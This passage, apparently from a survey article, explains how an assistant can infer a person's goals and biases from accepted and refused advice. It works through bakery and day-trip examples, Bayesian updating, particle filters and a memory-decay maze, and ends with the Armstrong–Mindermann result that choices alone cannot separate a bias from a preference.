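The baker makes four boxes 23 per cent of the time after the advice, but would do so 12 per cent of the time without it. An assistant that took credit every time the baker's choice matched its advice would therefore think it had about twice the influence it has. These percentages also depend heavily on how well the baker thinks of ideas unaided. If β₁ were 0.5, a tenth of β₂ as in the day-trip simulations, the same pessimistic baker would make four boxes 30 per cent of the time without advice and 65 per cent with it.

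The refusal is expensive because, if demand follows a bell curve, making four boxes earns about 1.9 more on average than making two, although the pessimist expects it to earn 0.4 less. Six boxes would earn about 0.7 more than four, because running out costs much more than storage. Even a baker who plans on the correct mean misses these extra earnings, since a single figure leaves out the chance of a busy day. In De Peuter and Kaski's terms, that baker is neither optimistic nor pessimistic but still has a limited view of the problem.

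The example also shows that a fixed α can overestimate how often a person follows advice. With the same fallback policy, an α of 13 per cent gives the pessimist the same 23 per cent chance of making four boxes. If the assistant then recommended six, the chance of the baker making six would be 15 per cent with that α, but below 5 per cent in the two-stage model, because six boxes look even more wasteful to this baker than four.

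### Biases as a distorted problem

Neither stage of the model has a term for pessimism. The baker weighs the options sensibly and is wrong only about demand. De Peuter and Kaski treat biases in general this way. They distinguish the real problem, E, from the version the person plans with, Ê, and calculate the person's Q-values on Ê. The parameters θ describe how E and Ê differ, and the choice rule stays the same.

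In the day trip, Ê differs from E in two ways. People estimate by eye how an extra stop would change their route, so De Peuter and Kaski replace the exact route calculation with a visual rule of thumb that psychologists have observed in people solving route puzzles. Everyone in the simulation uses this rule, and some people also have the 500-metre habit, which removes distant sites from the list of possible additions in Ê.

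A mistaken belief and a missing option have different effects on how a person responds to advice. The baker's single pessimistic figure implies that extra boxes never sell, so a higher profit per box would not change the decision. For someone who allowed for even a small chance of selling them, a high enough profit might outweigh the storage cost. Cutting that cost from 0.2 to 0.05 a box, however, would shrink the difference to −0.1, and the baker would then switch 38 per cent of the time. No change in price or quality would affect the choice of the person with the 500-metre habit, because the museum is not among the options they compare.

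De Peuter and Kaski's "anchoring bias", the 500-metre habit, is much narrower than what psychologists mean by the term. In psychology, anchoring usually means that people's estimates stay too close to a starting figure, even an arbitrary one. Someone who has just seen a hotel room for £300 may guess too high when asked the price of another. Evidence that people anchor on numbers is therefore not evidence for a 500-metre limit, or for any sharp limit.

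The two-stage model can represent several of the causes of refusal described earlier. Different goals enter through ω, and false beliefs and short planning enter through Ê. The model can't represent distrust, because it doesn't include the adviser's identity. It also treats a recommendation only as a reminder that an option exists, so when the assistant recommends four boxes, the pessimist doesn't consider whether the assistant knows something about demand, although a sensible person might.

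A modeller could add trust by increasing the apparent value of whatever the assistant recommends. A bonus of 0.4 would make the pessimistic baker equally likely to accept or refuse. The modeller could instead use α for the chance that the person considers the advice at all, and the logistic formula for what they do if they consider it. Either change adds another unknown, which the assistant would have to estimate from the same few choices.

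### People who plan well but stop early

In a softmax model, every departure from the best action comes from noise or false beliefs. Many people make mistakes because they plan correctly but run out of time or patience. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) shows why noise is a poor model of such mistakes. Somebody in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one might walk to the orange star when it is easy to find, but to the blue star when finding the orange one takes a harder search, even if the best route to it is no longer than before. Softmax over true values can't explain this switch, because the values are the same in both cases.

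Removing the boat tour lowers the trip's value by 0.167, and each of the three replacement sites then adds 0.111. Suppose the assistant recommends removing the tour, the person compares that with leaving the trip alone, and β₂ is 20. Somebody who looks one move ahead sees only the loss and accepts 3 per cent of the time. Acceptance rises to 25 per cent for a person who looks two moves ahead, 75 per cent for three moves and 97 per cent for four.

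If the modeller uses the true Q-values instead, the probability of acceptance is above 50 per cent at every positive β, so noise alone cannot explain why someone keeps refusing to give up the boat. An assistant with only noise in its model would have to conclude that the person prefers to keep the boat.

In the model of Jacob and colleagues, each person has a planning budget, such as the number of moves they look ahead. The budget can vary from one decision to the next, so the model assigns each person a probability distribution over budgets. To predict an action, the model computes what the person would do at each budget and averages the results, weighted by those probabilities. Fitting the model to behaviour gives estimates of what people want and how far they plan.

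The model uses *anytime* algorithms, which have a usable answer whenever they stop and improve it if they continue, so it doesn't need a separate calculation for each budget. A search that runs to twenty moves produces the answer for every smaller number of moves along the way, so checking all twenty budgets takes no longer than checking the largest.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated walkers in mazes with five exits, with planning depths from 1 to 20 moves. Their model predicted 44 per cent of the walkers' next moves correctly, compared with 20 per cent for softmax, and recovered the depths almost perfectly. Because they had generated the data from their own model, the test shows that the method can find planning budgets where they exist, but not that people have them.

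The budget model's advantage nearly disappeared on human data. In chess, it predicted 44.17 per cent of moves when the researchers grouped players by rating. A rival model, which varied how much players relied on search instead of instinct, predicted 43.77 per cent. In a game where one player describes a colour for another to identify, the budget model scored 84.0 per cent and softmax scored 83.9 when the researchers grouped players by skill. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the budget model scored 82.7 per cent and softmax scored 83.5.

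The better argument for budgets is that the estimates reflect players' skill and the conditions of the game. In chess, the estimated budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time to think. In the colour game, the weakest players described colours literally, while stronger ones sometimes considered how the listener would interpret their words. An assistant could use such an estimate to decide how to help. Jacob and colleagues suggest giving a hint at the start of a route to somebody who can't search far enough to find it.

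None of these tasks involved advice, so a modeller would have to combine the budget with a rule for accepting recommendations. The budget could be added to the two-stage model, in which De Peuter and Kaski calculate Q-values by searching up to three moves ahead in the day trip and two in the stock problem, with the same limit for everyone. Making that limit one of the unknown parameters in θ would turn it into a planning budget. This would again mean inferring more from little evidence, since a day-tripper may make thirty choices, whereas the smaller of the two chess datasets held about 75,000 moves.

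Forgetting can limit good reasoning in a similar way, as in the memory-decay model of Zhu, Katt and Kaski.

### Models learned from behaviour

All the models so far require somebody to decide in advance how people think. The alternative is to collect many examples of people responding to advice and train a program to predict the response. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses a small two-layer neural network. Its inputs are the features of the task, the AI's recommendation and the AI's explanation, which highlights the features that mattered most. The network also receives each feature multiplied by its weight in the explanation, so that it can learn whether people pay more attention to what the AI highlights. Training adjusts the network to give people's actual decisions the highest possible probability.

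How advice is presented may matter as well as its content. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) sets out a single framework for predicting people's decisions when they see an AI's recommendation immediately, see it later, or see only an explanation. *From Text to Trust* (Li, 2025) models how a language model's written analysis of a recommendation affects people's decisions. In a randomised experiment, showing people the analysis of every feature did not significantly improve their decisions. When the learned model of people's decisions chose which analysis to show, people became better at relying on the AI when they should.

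Training these networks requires data from many people doing the same task with the same kind of help. A bank that gives similar investment advice to thousands of customers may have enough, but the trip planner has no data when its first user starts.

Researchers have tried to get around this by training one large model on many kinds of human behaviour. The best-known example is Centaur, by Binz and colleagues (2025). They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The collection contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Pirolli (2025) notes in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur predicted behaviour better than all the models psychologists had built for particular tasks.

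Pirolli nevertheless argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because predicting a person's choice doesn't explain how the person made it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly warns that researchers should examine the training data carefully before drawing conclusions from such a model's performance. The practical concern for an assistant is that the model may have learned patterns that hold only in its training experiments.

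In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Before this training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the participants' actual choices a typical probability of 48 per cent. Training raised this to 59 per cent, about the same as their reproduction of Centaur. Using a model more than twenty times as large added only about one percentage point.

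Model size mattered much more in experiments unlike those in the training data. On eighteen new experiments, the typical probability ranged from 36 to 45 per cent across the eight models that were easiest to compare. Only three of the fourteen trained models did better on these experiments than the best model without the extra training. A small model may therefore be enough if an assistant has data from its own task, but success on familiar tasks is weak evidence of how well the model will do on a new one.

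Oh and Gobet also checked whether the models were ignoring the task and just continuing the pattern of a person's earlier choices. They hid what participants saw and the feedback they received, but left the choices in place. This removed 75.7 per cent of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so the models had been using the information in the task.

An ordinary chatbot would probably predict whether this person would accept a museum less accurately than a model trained on human choices. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. The assistant versions were consistently worse at predicting what people did. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations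 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason, but it was larger in recent models than in older ones. Training on human choices had the opposite effect, with Centaur improving on its starting model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training data.

Binz and colleagues also gave the models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results. This hardly changed how well the models predicted individual choices. A profile of the day-tripper is therefore unlikely to help much in predicting which sites they will refuse.

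A person's earlier decisions may be more useful than what they say. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 42 people who each played a six-round game with five AI agents. In every round, both players could talk before choosing to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got two points. If only one defected, the defector got three and the other got none. Eight language models then tried to predict each choice from the earlier decisions, the conversation or both.

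For a random pair of rounds, one in which the person cooperated and one in which they defected, the models rated cooperation more likely in the correct round 80 per cent of the time when given only the decisions. The figure was 70 per cent with only the conversations and 79 per cent with both. The conversations still changed individual predictions, because the models relied on what people said. When someone announced a choice that they had not yet made in that game, adding the conversation raised the predicted chance that they would keep their word from 13 to 69 per cent. People kept their word 40 per cent of the time.

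A day-tripper has little reason to deceive a trip planner, so their statements should be more reliable than those of people in this game, who could gain by breaking a promise. Even so, a day-tripper who says "good idea, maybe later" may just be polite. The models' predictions also largely missed the effect of the other player's character. People cooperated in 70.6 per cent of rounds with an agreeable agent and 54.5 per cent with an extraverted one, while the predictions were 64.5 and 63.1 per cent. A language model may be similarly poor at predicting how a person's response to advice depends on the adviser.

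An assistant can accurately predict a person's choice without knowing whether it was good for them. A network might correctly predict that the baker will make two boxes without separating the baker's goals from their beliefs about demand. De Peuter and Kaski allow designers to learn the response model from behaviour on similar problems, but the model must still depend on ω and θ, which records of people's choices do not contain.

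Learned models can still help a designer improve a model with meaningful parameters. Oh and Gobet recommend using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. If a trained network predicts bakers' responses much better than the two-stage model does, the two-stage model is missing a regular pattern in those responses, and the designer can look for it in the decisions where the gap is widest. The designer can also use a language model to suggest what is missing. Oh and Gobet describe a system called GeCCo, in which a language model writes candidate models of human choice as short computer programs. The programs predicted behaviour at least as well as Centaur and the best models written by hand, and a designer can read them and see what each parameter does.

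## Inferring goals and biases from accepted and rejected advice

A response model predicts what a person will do from their goals and biases. The assistant has to reason in the other direction, from what the person did to the goals and biases behind it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, does this in two steps. The assistant multiplies the prior probability of each pair of goal and bias by the probability that such a person would have acted as this one did. It then normalises the results, which means dividing them all by their total so that they add up to one:

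$$P(\omega,\theta \mid s,a',a) = \frac{P(\omega,\theta)\,\hat{\pi}(a \mid s,a';\theta,\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'',\theta''} P(\omega'',\theta'')\,\hat{\pi}(a \mid s,a';\theta'',\omega'')}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every pair that the designer allowed for. The same formula handles acceptances, refusals and sites that the person adds unprompted, and the posterior from one round becomes the prior for the next. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) evaluates language models that recommend flights to a user whose preferences are hidden against an ideal assistant of this kind.

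### Four possible day-trippers

Suppose the trip planner's assistant considers four kinds of person, who either like or dislike art and either have or lack a habit of refusing distant stops. It gives each kind a probability of one quarter. As before, the person refuses the distant art museum and then accepts the gallery on their route. This time, people with the habit accept a distant museum one time in twenty, whatever their tastes.

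| Possible person | Prior | Chance of refusing the museum | After the refusal | Chance of accepting the gallery | After the acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes art, no habit | 25% | 0.1 | 3% | 0.9 | 8% |
| Dislikes art, no habit | 25% | 0.9 | 31% | 0.1 | 8% |
| Likes art, has the habit | 25% | 0.95 | 33% | 0.9 | 76% |
| Dislikes art, has the habit | 25% | 0.95 | 33% | 0.1 | 8% |

In the first round, multiplying gives 0.025, 0.225, 0.2375 and 0.2375. Dividing each by their total, 0.725, gives the fourth column. The probability of the habit rises from 50 to 66 per cent, and the probability that the person likes art falls to 36 per cent. After the gallery, both are 84 per cent.

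The probability of the habit rises a second time, from 66 to 84 per cent, only because the assistant tracks goals and biases as pairs. After the refusal, the probability that the person has the habit is 90 per cent if they like art and only 51 per cent if they do not. An assistant that kept separate probabilities for the habit and for liking art would lose this connection and leave the probability of the habit at 66 per cent.

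Leaving the habit out of the model causes a larger error. An assistant that allowed only for differences in taste would cut the probability that the person likes art from 50 to 10 per cent after the refusal, then raise it back to 50 per cent after the acceptance. An assistant that assumed everybody has the habit would reach 90 per cent in this case, but it would have little reason to recommend a distant museum to anyone.

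People seem to reason about each other in a similar way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) modelled people with false beliefs and people who plan inconsistently over time, for instance by giving in to a temptation they had meant to avoid. The program inferred their preferences while allowing for both problems. Human participants who saw the same choices also explained them by systematic errors. This suggests that joint inference comes naturally to people, although it can't show that their inferences are correct.

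A bias can even make a person's goals easier to infer. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan give the example of a person choosing where to move near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole regardless of which reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the move. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. This helps the assistant only if its model includes optimism, since otherwise it may misread why the person took the risk.

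### Advice worth giving for what it reveals

After the first refusal, the assistant could have recommended a second distant art museum instead of the gallery. Another refusal would have raised the probability of the habit only from 66 to 69 per cent. Even ten refusals of distant museums in a row would raise it only to 77 per cent, because people who dislike art refuse them almost as often as people with the habit do.

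Information theory can measure how much the assistant would learn from the person's response to each recommendation. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. At this point, the person's response to the gallery would provide an average of 0.50 bits about which of the four kinds of person they are, while their response to a second distant museum would provide 0.10. De Peuter and Kaski make the general point that the assistant learns most from advice that different kinds of people react to very differently.

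How much a recommendation reveals also depends on what the assistant already knows. If the person has already accepted the gallery, they probably like art, so the distant museum is a good test of the habit. Accepting the museum would lower the probability of the habit from 50 to 6 per cent, and refusing would raise it to 84. If the person has refused the gallery, they probably dislike art, which would also explain refusing the museum, so a second refusal would raise the probability of the habit only to 54 per cent.

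Some of the most informative recommendations are ones that the person will probably refuse. Zhu and colleagues proved this for the model in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, where proposals further from the current state are harder to judge. With β as the choice precision, the probability of acceptance is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]}}$$

Here Δ*V* is how much the proposal would gain the person, *d* is its distance from the current state, and *g*(*d*) is the burden of judging it, which grows with distance. The parameter ρ measures how much that burden puts this person off. The information that one response gives about ρ is

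$$I = \beta^2 g(d)^2\, p(1-p)$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the person is equally likely to accept or refuse. But *g*(*d*)² keeps growing with distance, because ρ affects the response to a large change much more than the response to a small one. The most informative proposal is therefore always further away than the one the person is equally likely to accept or refuse, as long as the burden eventually outgrows the gain. In the paper's illustration, the gain equals the distance, the burden is the distance squared, β is 1 and ρ is 0.5. The person is equally likely to accept or refuse at a distance of 2. Their response is most informative at a distance of about 3, where they accept only 17 per cent of the time and their response gives about three times as much information as at 2.

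An assistant that tried only to get its proposals accepted would never make that proposal. Zhu and colleagues used a simulated task with two rounds and two possible destinations to test what such an assistant would miss. The person's preferred destination is worth 5 to them and the other is worth 4, so they may well accept either, and accepting one is weak evidence of which they prefer. Each route also has an intermediate stop, worth 1 on the preferred route and −3 on the other, so the person is likely to accept the stop only if it is on the preferred route.

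The planner that took account of what it would learn began with an intermediate stop in all 200 runs, and the person ended at their preferred destination 81.5 per cent of the time. A second planner looked equally far ahead but assumed that the first response would not change its beliefs. It always proposed a destination immediately and succeeded 55.5 per cent of the time. The person benefited much less than these success rates suggest, as the average value of where they ended up rose only from 4.54 to 4.73. Testing helps most when the second-best outcome is much worse than the best, and in this case it was nearly as good.

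Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that observing a person's actions alone cannot reveal certain fixed distortions in how that person perceives results. They also prove that deliberately making an option fail can reveal confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, though a trip planner could hardly do this to its customers.

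### Particle filters

Four kinds of person are few enough to work through by hand, but the day trip has 20 topics, which give more than a million combinations of interests even before counting the habit or the person's price tolerance. De Peuter and Kaski therefore used a *particle filter*, which tracks a random sample of the possibilities. Each particle is one fully specified imaginary person, such as one who likes art and trams, has a moderate price limit and refuses distant stops. The filter draws the particles from the prior and gives each a weight. After every choice, it multiplies each weight by the probability that this imaginary person would have made that choice, then normalises the weights. To find the probability that the real person likes art, the assistant adds up the weights of the imaginary people who like art.

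The day-trip assistant used 1,024 particles and the stock-problem assistant used 2,048. In the day trip, the assistant inferred the bias parameters with 95 per cent accuracy after two interactions. The sharp 500-metre limit probably made this easy. Under the paper's settings, only about 9 per cent of sites are within 500 metres of the starting point. Somebody with the habit would never choose a first site beyond that limit, but somebody without it who chose almost at random usually would. A first site inside the limit would therefore be enough to raise the probability of the habit from 50 to about 92 per cent, and one outside it would rule the habit out.

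The simulated people also behaved almost exactly as the assistant's response model predicted. The one deliberate difference was in β₁, which describes how well a person thinks of ideas unaided. The assistant assumed it was 2 for everyone, although it varied from person to person. De Peuter and Kaski report that this simplification did not affect the quality of the help.

As evidence accumulates, a few particles tend to gain almost all the weight, a problem called *degeneracy*. The usual remedy is *resampling*, which draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to their weights. Heavy particles multiply and light ones tend to disappear. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) gives an example of four particles with weights 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. Resampling them has an 85 per cent chance of producing four copies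 of the first. The filter would then contain only one imaginary person, and no later evidence could bring back the other three.

Losing variety this way is particularly harmful when the hidden facts are fixed. In a filter that tracks a moving animal, the particles' positions spread out again as the animal moves. Nothing spreads out the values of fixed parameters, so each resampling leaves fewer distinct values, as *Statistical modelling of individual animal movement* (2016) explains. The surviving particles gather around the value that best fits the evidence so far. *Parameter Learning and Change Detection Using a Particle Filter With Accelerated Adaptation* (2018) points out that this value may be wrong after a limited number of observations.

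Most remedies add new values near the surviving ones. For the day-tripper, a filter could copy a heavily weighted particle and change one of its topics, so that the copy of "likes art and trams" becomes "likes only art". These methods take more computation and lose some of the simplicity that makes particle filters attractive.

Some hidden facts do change while the assistant watches. A person may revise a plan halfway through carrying it out, so in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues give every particle both a goal and a partial plan. When some of the hidden facts are fixed and others change, a *nested* particle filter can track them in two layers. The outer particles are possible values of the fixed parameters, and each has its own set of inner particles for the changing state. Crisan and Míguez (2013), in *Nested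 particle filters for online parameter estimation in discrete-time state-space Markov models*, proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the filter's error shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}$$

where *N* is the number of outer particles and *M* is the number of inner particles for each of them. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many in each layer, or sixteen times as many inner particles in total. The version in *Uniform convergence over time of a nested particle filtering scheme* (2016) also shifts the outer particles by small random amounts at every step, to keep them from collapsing onto a few values.

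### Forgetful people in a maze

*More Than Irrational*, which Zhu and colleagues posted in November 2025, uses a nested filter to study forgetfulness in simulated people. Each person walks through a small T-shaped maze with an object, such as a ball, in a room at the bottom. The goal is the end at the top that has the same object. The person starts in the hallway and can see only the three-by-three block of squares around them. They earn a reward for reaching the goal, and a larger one for reaching it quickly. A person with perfect memory does best by stepping down, seeing the object, and walking straight to the matching end.

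The bias parameter θ is the memory decay rate, the probability that the person forgets each remembered sighting of the object at each step. If θ is 0.4, a single sighting survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or 22 per cent. A person who had three sightings in memory three steps ago still remembers at least one of them 52 per cent of the time. The person works out where the goal probably is from whatever they still remember, then chooses the best action given that belief.

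Zhu and colleagues calculated the best behaviour separately for each decay rate, so the simulated people plan around their own forgetfulness. At a rate of 0.4, they look at the object for longer before they leave. At 0.7, they sometimes forget it on the way to the turn and go back to check. At 1, they forget each sighting immediately, so they skip the room and guess. An assistant that assumed people remember perfectly might interpret the trips back as random error, or even as a liking for the bottom room. Real people may plan less well around a poor memory, because they may not know how poor it is.

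The assistant sees the person's moves and everything the person sees, but not what they remember. Calculating the posterior exactly would mean adding up every way in which the memories could have decayed, and the number of ways soon becomes unmanageable. In the nested filter, the outer particles are possible decay rates and the inner particles are possible memories. After each move, the filter goes through four steps:

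1. It lets each possible memory decay by one more step, at the rate set by its outer particle.
2. It works out what somebody with that memory would believe, and how likely they would be to make the move that the assistant saw.
3. It multiplies the weight of each possible memory by that probability.
4. It multiplies the weight of each decay rate by the average probability across its possible memories, giving heavier memories more influence, and normalises the weights in both layers.

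Zhu and colleagues ran the filter for 100 steps on people with decay rates from 0 to 1, in increments of 0.1, and repeated the test with five random seeds. They measured the error as the gap between the true rate and the mean of the posterior. The error was 90 per cent lower at step 45 than after the first step, and 95 per cent lower at step 78. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. The final error averaged 0.0087. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the posterior was split between 0.4 and 0.6 for some time, since people with either rate often make the same moves.

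The task was easier than the day trip in two ways. The assistant knew the person's reward function, so it had to infer only the bias and the current state of their memory. The true decay rate was also always one of the eleven values the assistant considered. The results therefore show that an assistant can infer a memory limit from behaviour when its model is right and it knows the goal, but not that it could infer the limit and the goal together.

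The filter was slower and less accurate at one extreme of the setting that controls how randomly people act. It is unclear which extreme, because the paper defines high values as meaning more consistent choices but later describes them as more random.

In a further simulation, an assistant used these estimates to choose how to help. At each step, it could stay silent, remind the person of something they had seen, or tell them which way to go. Silence carried no penalty, a reminder carried a small one, and direct advice carried a larger one. The assistant had access to the goal's location. It used reinforcement learning to learn which kind of help to give, while fixed rules supplied the content of each reminder or piece of advice.

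The assistant learned to give little help to people with decay rates of 0.3 or below. At rates from 0.4 to 0.8, it gave many more reminders and more direct advice. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on direct advice at critical moments, since the person would probably forget a reminder at once. In a representative run, moderately forgetful people received reminders shortly before they had to choose a direction, and a person with no memory received only direct advice, on the last step. The paper does not report how much more often people reached the goal because of this help.

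The learned policy also depends on how Zhu and colleagues assumed people would respond. Their simulated people always believe a reminder, but follow direct advice only when they are uncertain enough about what to do. In this maze, forgetting seems to leave people unsure rather than confidently wrong, so those who most need advice are also the most willing to take it. Someone with a clear memory of the wrong object would be confident and would refuse advice, and the assistant could not count on a reminder to correct them.

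### Confident and wrong

An assistant's posterior can settle on the wrong answer if the right one was never among its particles. De Peuter and Kaski found signs of this in the day-trip simulations. Late in the planning, the assistant's uncertainty about what the person wanted was low, but the error in its estimates was still high. The same happened with every method they compared. They attribute this to the particles being unable to cover all the possible reward functions.

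By a rough calculation, with the 30 per cent prior on each topic, a randomly drawn particle matches the person on any one topic with probability 0.3² + 0.7², or 0.58, and on all 20 topics about once in 54,000 draws. With 1,024 particles, the chance that even one has exactly the right interests is below 2 per cent, and the closest typically gets about two topics wrong. De Peuter and Kaski did not refresh the particles during the trip, so the gaps left by the first draw were never filled.

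The four-case example shows how a gap like this can produce false confidence. Suppose the person likes art and has the habit, but the assistant's sample includes only the other three kinds of person. The person refuses one distant museum and then accepts three nearby galleries. With all four kinds in its sample, the assistant would be 90 per cent sure that the person likes art and has the habit. With only three, it becomes 97.5 per cent sure that the person likes art and does not have the habit. It is right about art but wrong about the habit, so it will go on recommending distant museums. More acceptances of nearby galleries would make it surer still, since the first three already make the two kinds of person in its sample who dislike art very unlikely.

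Normalising hides the problem because dividing by the total shows only how well each particle fits compared with the others, even if all of them fit badly. The total is a better warning, because it is the probability that the assistant had given to what the person actually did. Over these four responses, that probability was 2.5 per cent for the assistant with the gap and 19 per cent for the assistant with all four kinds. A designer who records these totals may notice that a person keeps doing things to which the assistant gave a low probability, even when its posterior looks settled.

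## Why choices alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

A low total can show a designer that every explanation in the assistant's model fits the person badly, but it can't reveal a wrong explanation that fits as well as the right one. Suppose a second day-tripper loves art as much as the first and has no bias, but likes compact days, so any stop more than 500 metres from the rest of the route spoils the trip for them. They refuse the same distant museum and accept the same nearby gallery as the person with the 500-metre habit, even though the museum would improve that person's day. If distant stops bother the second person enough, the response model gives both people practically the same chance of making any addition. An assistant that starts with equal odds on the two explanations will therefore still have about equal odds after a hundred refusals.

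A person's goals and biases are *identifiable* if the available observations could single them out. The person's choices alone cannot do this, no matter how many we observe.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, beliefs and biases. The person's policy is what the planner produces from the reward:

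$$\pi = p(R)$$

The observer in the argument already knows the whole policy π, so watching for longer would add no information. The observer still has to infer *p* and *R* from π.

Any reward function can be made to match a person's choices, π, by pairing it with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Several pairs of planner and reward function therefore fit the day-tripper with the 500-metre habit, and the museum was good advice under some of them but not under others.

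| Planner | Reward | What follows about the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses sensibly among additions within 500 metres | Likes art | Good advice, which the person wrongly refused |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Bad advice, like any other change to their behaviour |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Good advice, like any other change to their behaviour |
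| Follows a fixed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Neither good nor bad, since nothing matters to the person |
| Does the opposite of the planner in the top row | The top row's reward with its sign reversed | Bad advice, and accepting the gallery was a mistake |

The bottom row works for every planner. Armstrong and Mindermann define −*p* as the planner that treats a reward *R* the way *p* would treat −*R*. Given the reward −*R*, −*p* therefore behaves as *p* does given *R*, because the two minus signs cancel.

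The same cancellation occurs in the two-stage response model, because the softmax rule depends only on the choice precision multiplied by the value of each option. The pessimistic baker valued two boxes of croissants at 2.0 and four at 1.6, with a precision of 5. A baker who valued them at −2.0 and −1.6, with a precision of −5, would make two boxes, and refuse the advice to make four, just as often. The model excludes this second baker only because its designers require the precision to be positive, which amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what they want.

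Without such an assumption, an assistant can't even limit the harm it might do. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They argue in four steps that preferring simple explanations fails here.

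1. Anyone who has a planner and reward that fit can compute the policy by applying one to the other. Describing the policy therefore takes at most slightly more code than describing the simplest pair.
2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into one of the absurd pairs, such as the fixed policy with a reward of zero. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
3. The pair that most people would call reasonable contains extra information, because it also specifies how much each mistake costs the person. The policy records that the day-tripper refused the museum, but not that refusing cost them 0.083.
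4. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes hardly any code, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the third step is a conjecture. They support it with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person when the question is worded differently. They also point out that a full account of a bias has to explain many details, such as why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

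This step is less convincing for De Peuter and Kaski's simulated day-trippers than for real ones. A short program containing the 500-metre rule and a list of favourite topics generates everything a simulated person does, so the reasonable pair may be among the simplest. The absurd pairs would be only a few instructions longer. Whether that difference is enough to reject them depends on the programming language and on how heavily the prior penalises each extra instruction. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, measuring running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem, and neither does limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward alone.

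A preference for compact trips is a more realistic alternative explanation than any of these, and a better experiment could test for it. De Peuter and Kaski's second assistant, which can change the trip itself, could add the museum. Someone who prefers compact trips would remove it, while someone with the habit would keep it, because the habit limits only what they think of adding.

Even then, another reward fits the person's choices. Perhaps they mind adding a distant stop but don't mind having one. Like the habit, this reward predicts that they refuse the museum when the assistant recommends it and keep it when the assistant adds it. Most people would dismiss such a preference as strange. They would probably be right, but they would be relying on a view about what people want, which no record of this person's choices could supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call such views *normative assumptions*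 and compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts alone never establish what ought to be.

### Fixing the possible biases in advance

One reply is to list the biases a person might have and infer only which ones are present. Evans and colleagues did this with false beliefs and with *hyperbolic discounting*, which makes people value a reward much more when it is close. Each possible person in their model had tastes, beliefs about which restaurants were open, a strength of discounting and a level of noise in their choices. Some of the people who discounted foresaw their later temptations, and others did not.

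In an example from Evans and colleagues, somebody walks through a small town three times and eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Under a model without temptation, the best explanation is that they prefer doughnuts and the café visit is noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a 59 per cent probability, not far from even odds, that they prefer the café, because their route to it sometimes takes them past the doughnuts. That probability rises if the modeller assumes from the start that people are less likely to choose very noisily, so the conclusion depends partly on the prior.

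The model also needs a definition of "prefer." Here, a person prefers the option that would have the higher total value if they didn't discount later effects. Whether that patient point of view is the person's real one is a philosophical question that we can't answer from the data.

The 120 people who judged similar walks for Evans and colleagues rated temptation the most plausible explanation. They had already seen the walker choose the café twice, so they had good reason to think the walker preferred it. People often agree about each other's mistakes despite the impossibility result. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation is that people share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation.

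### Learning the bias from data

Listing biases in advance risks leaving out the one that matters. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner instead. They used a neural network that imitates planning and adjusted it to fit what people did. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption alone cannot distinguish a person who maximises *R* from one who minimises −*R*, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

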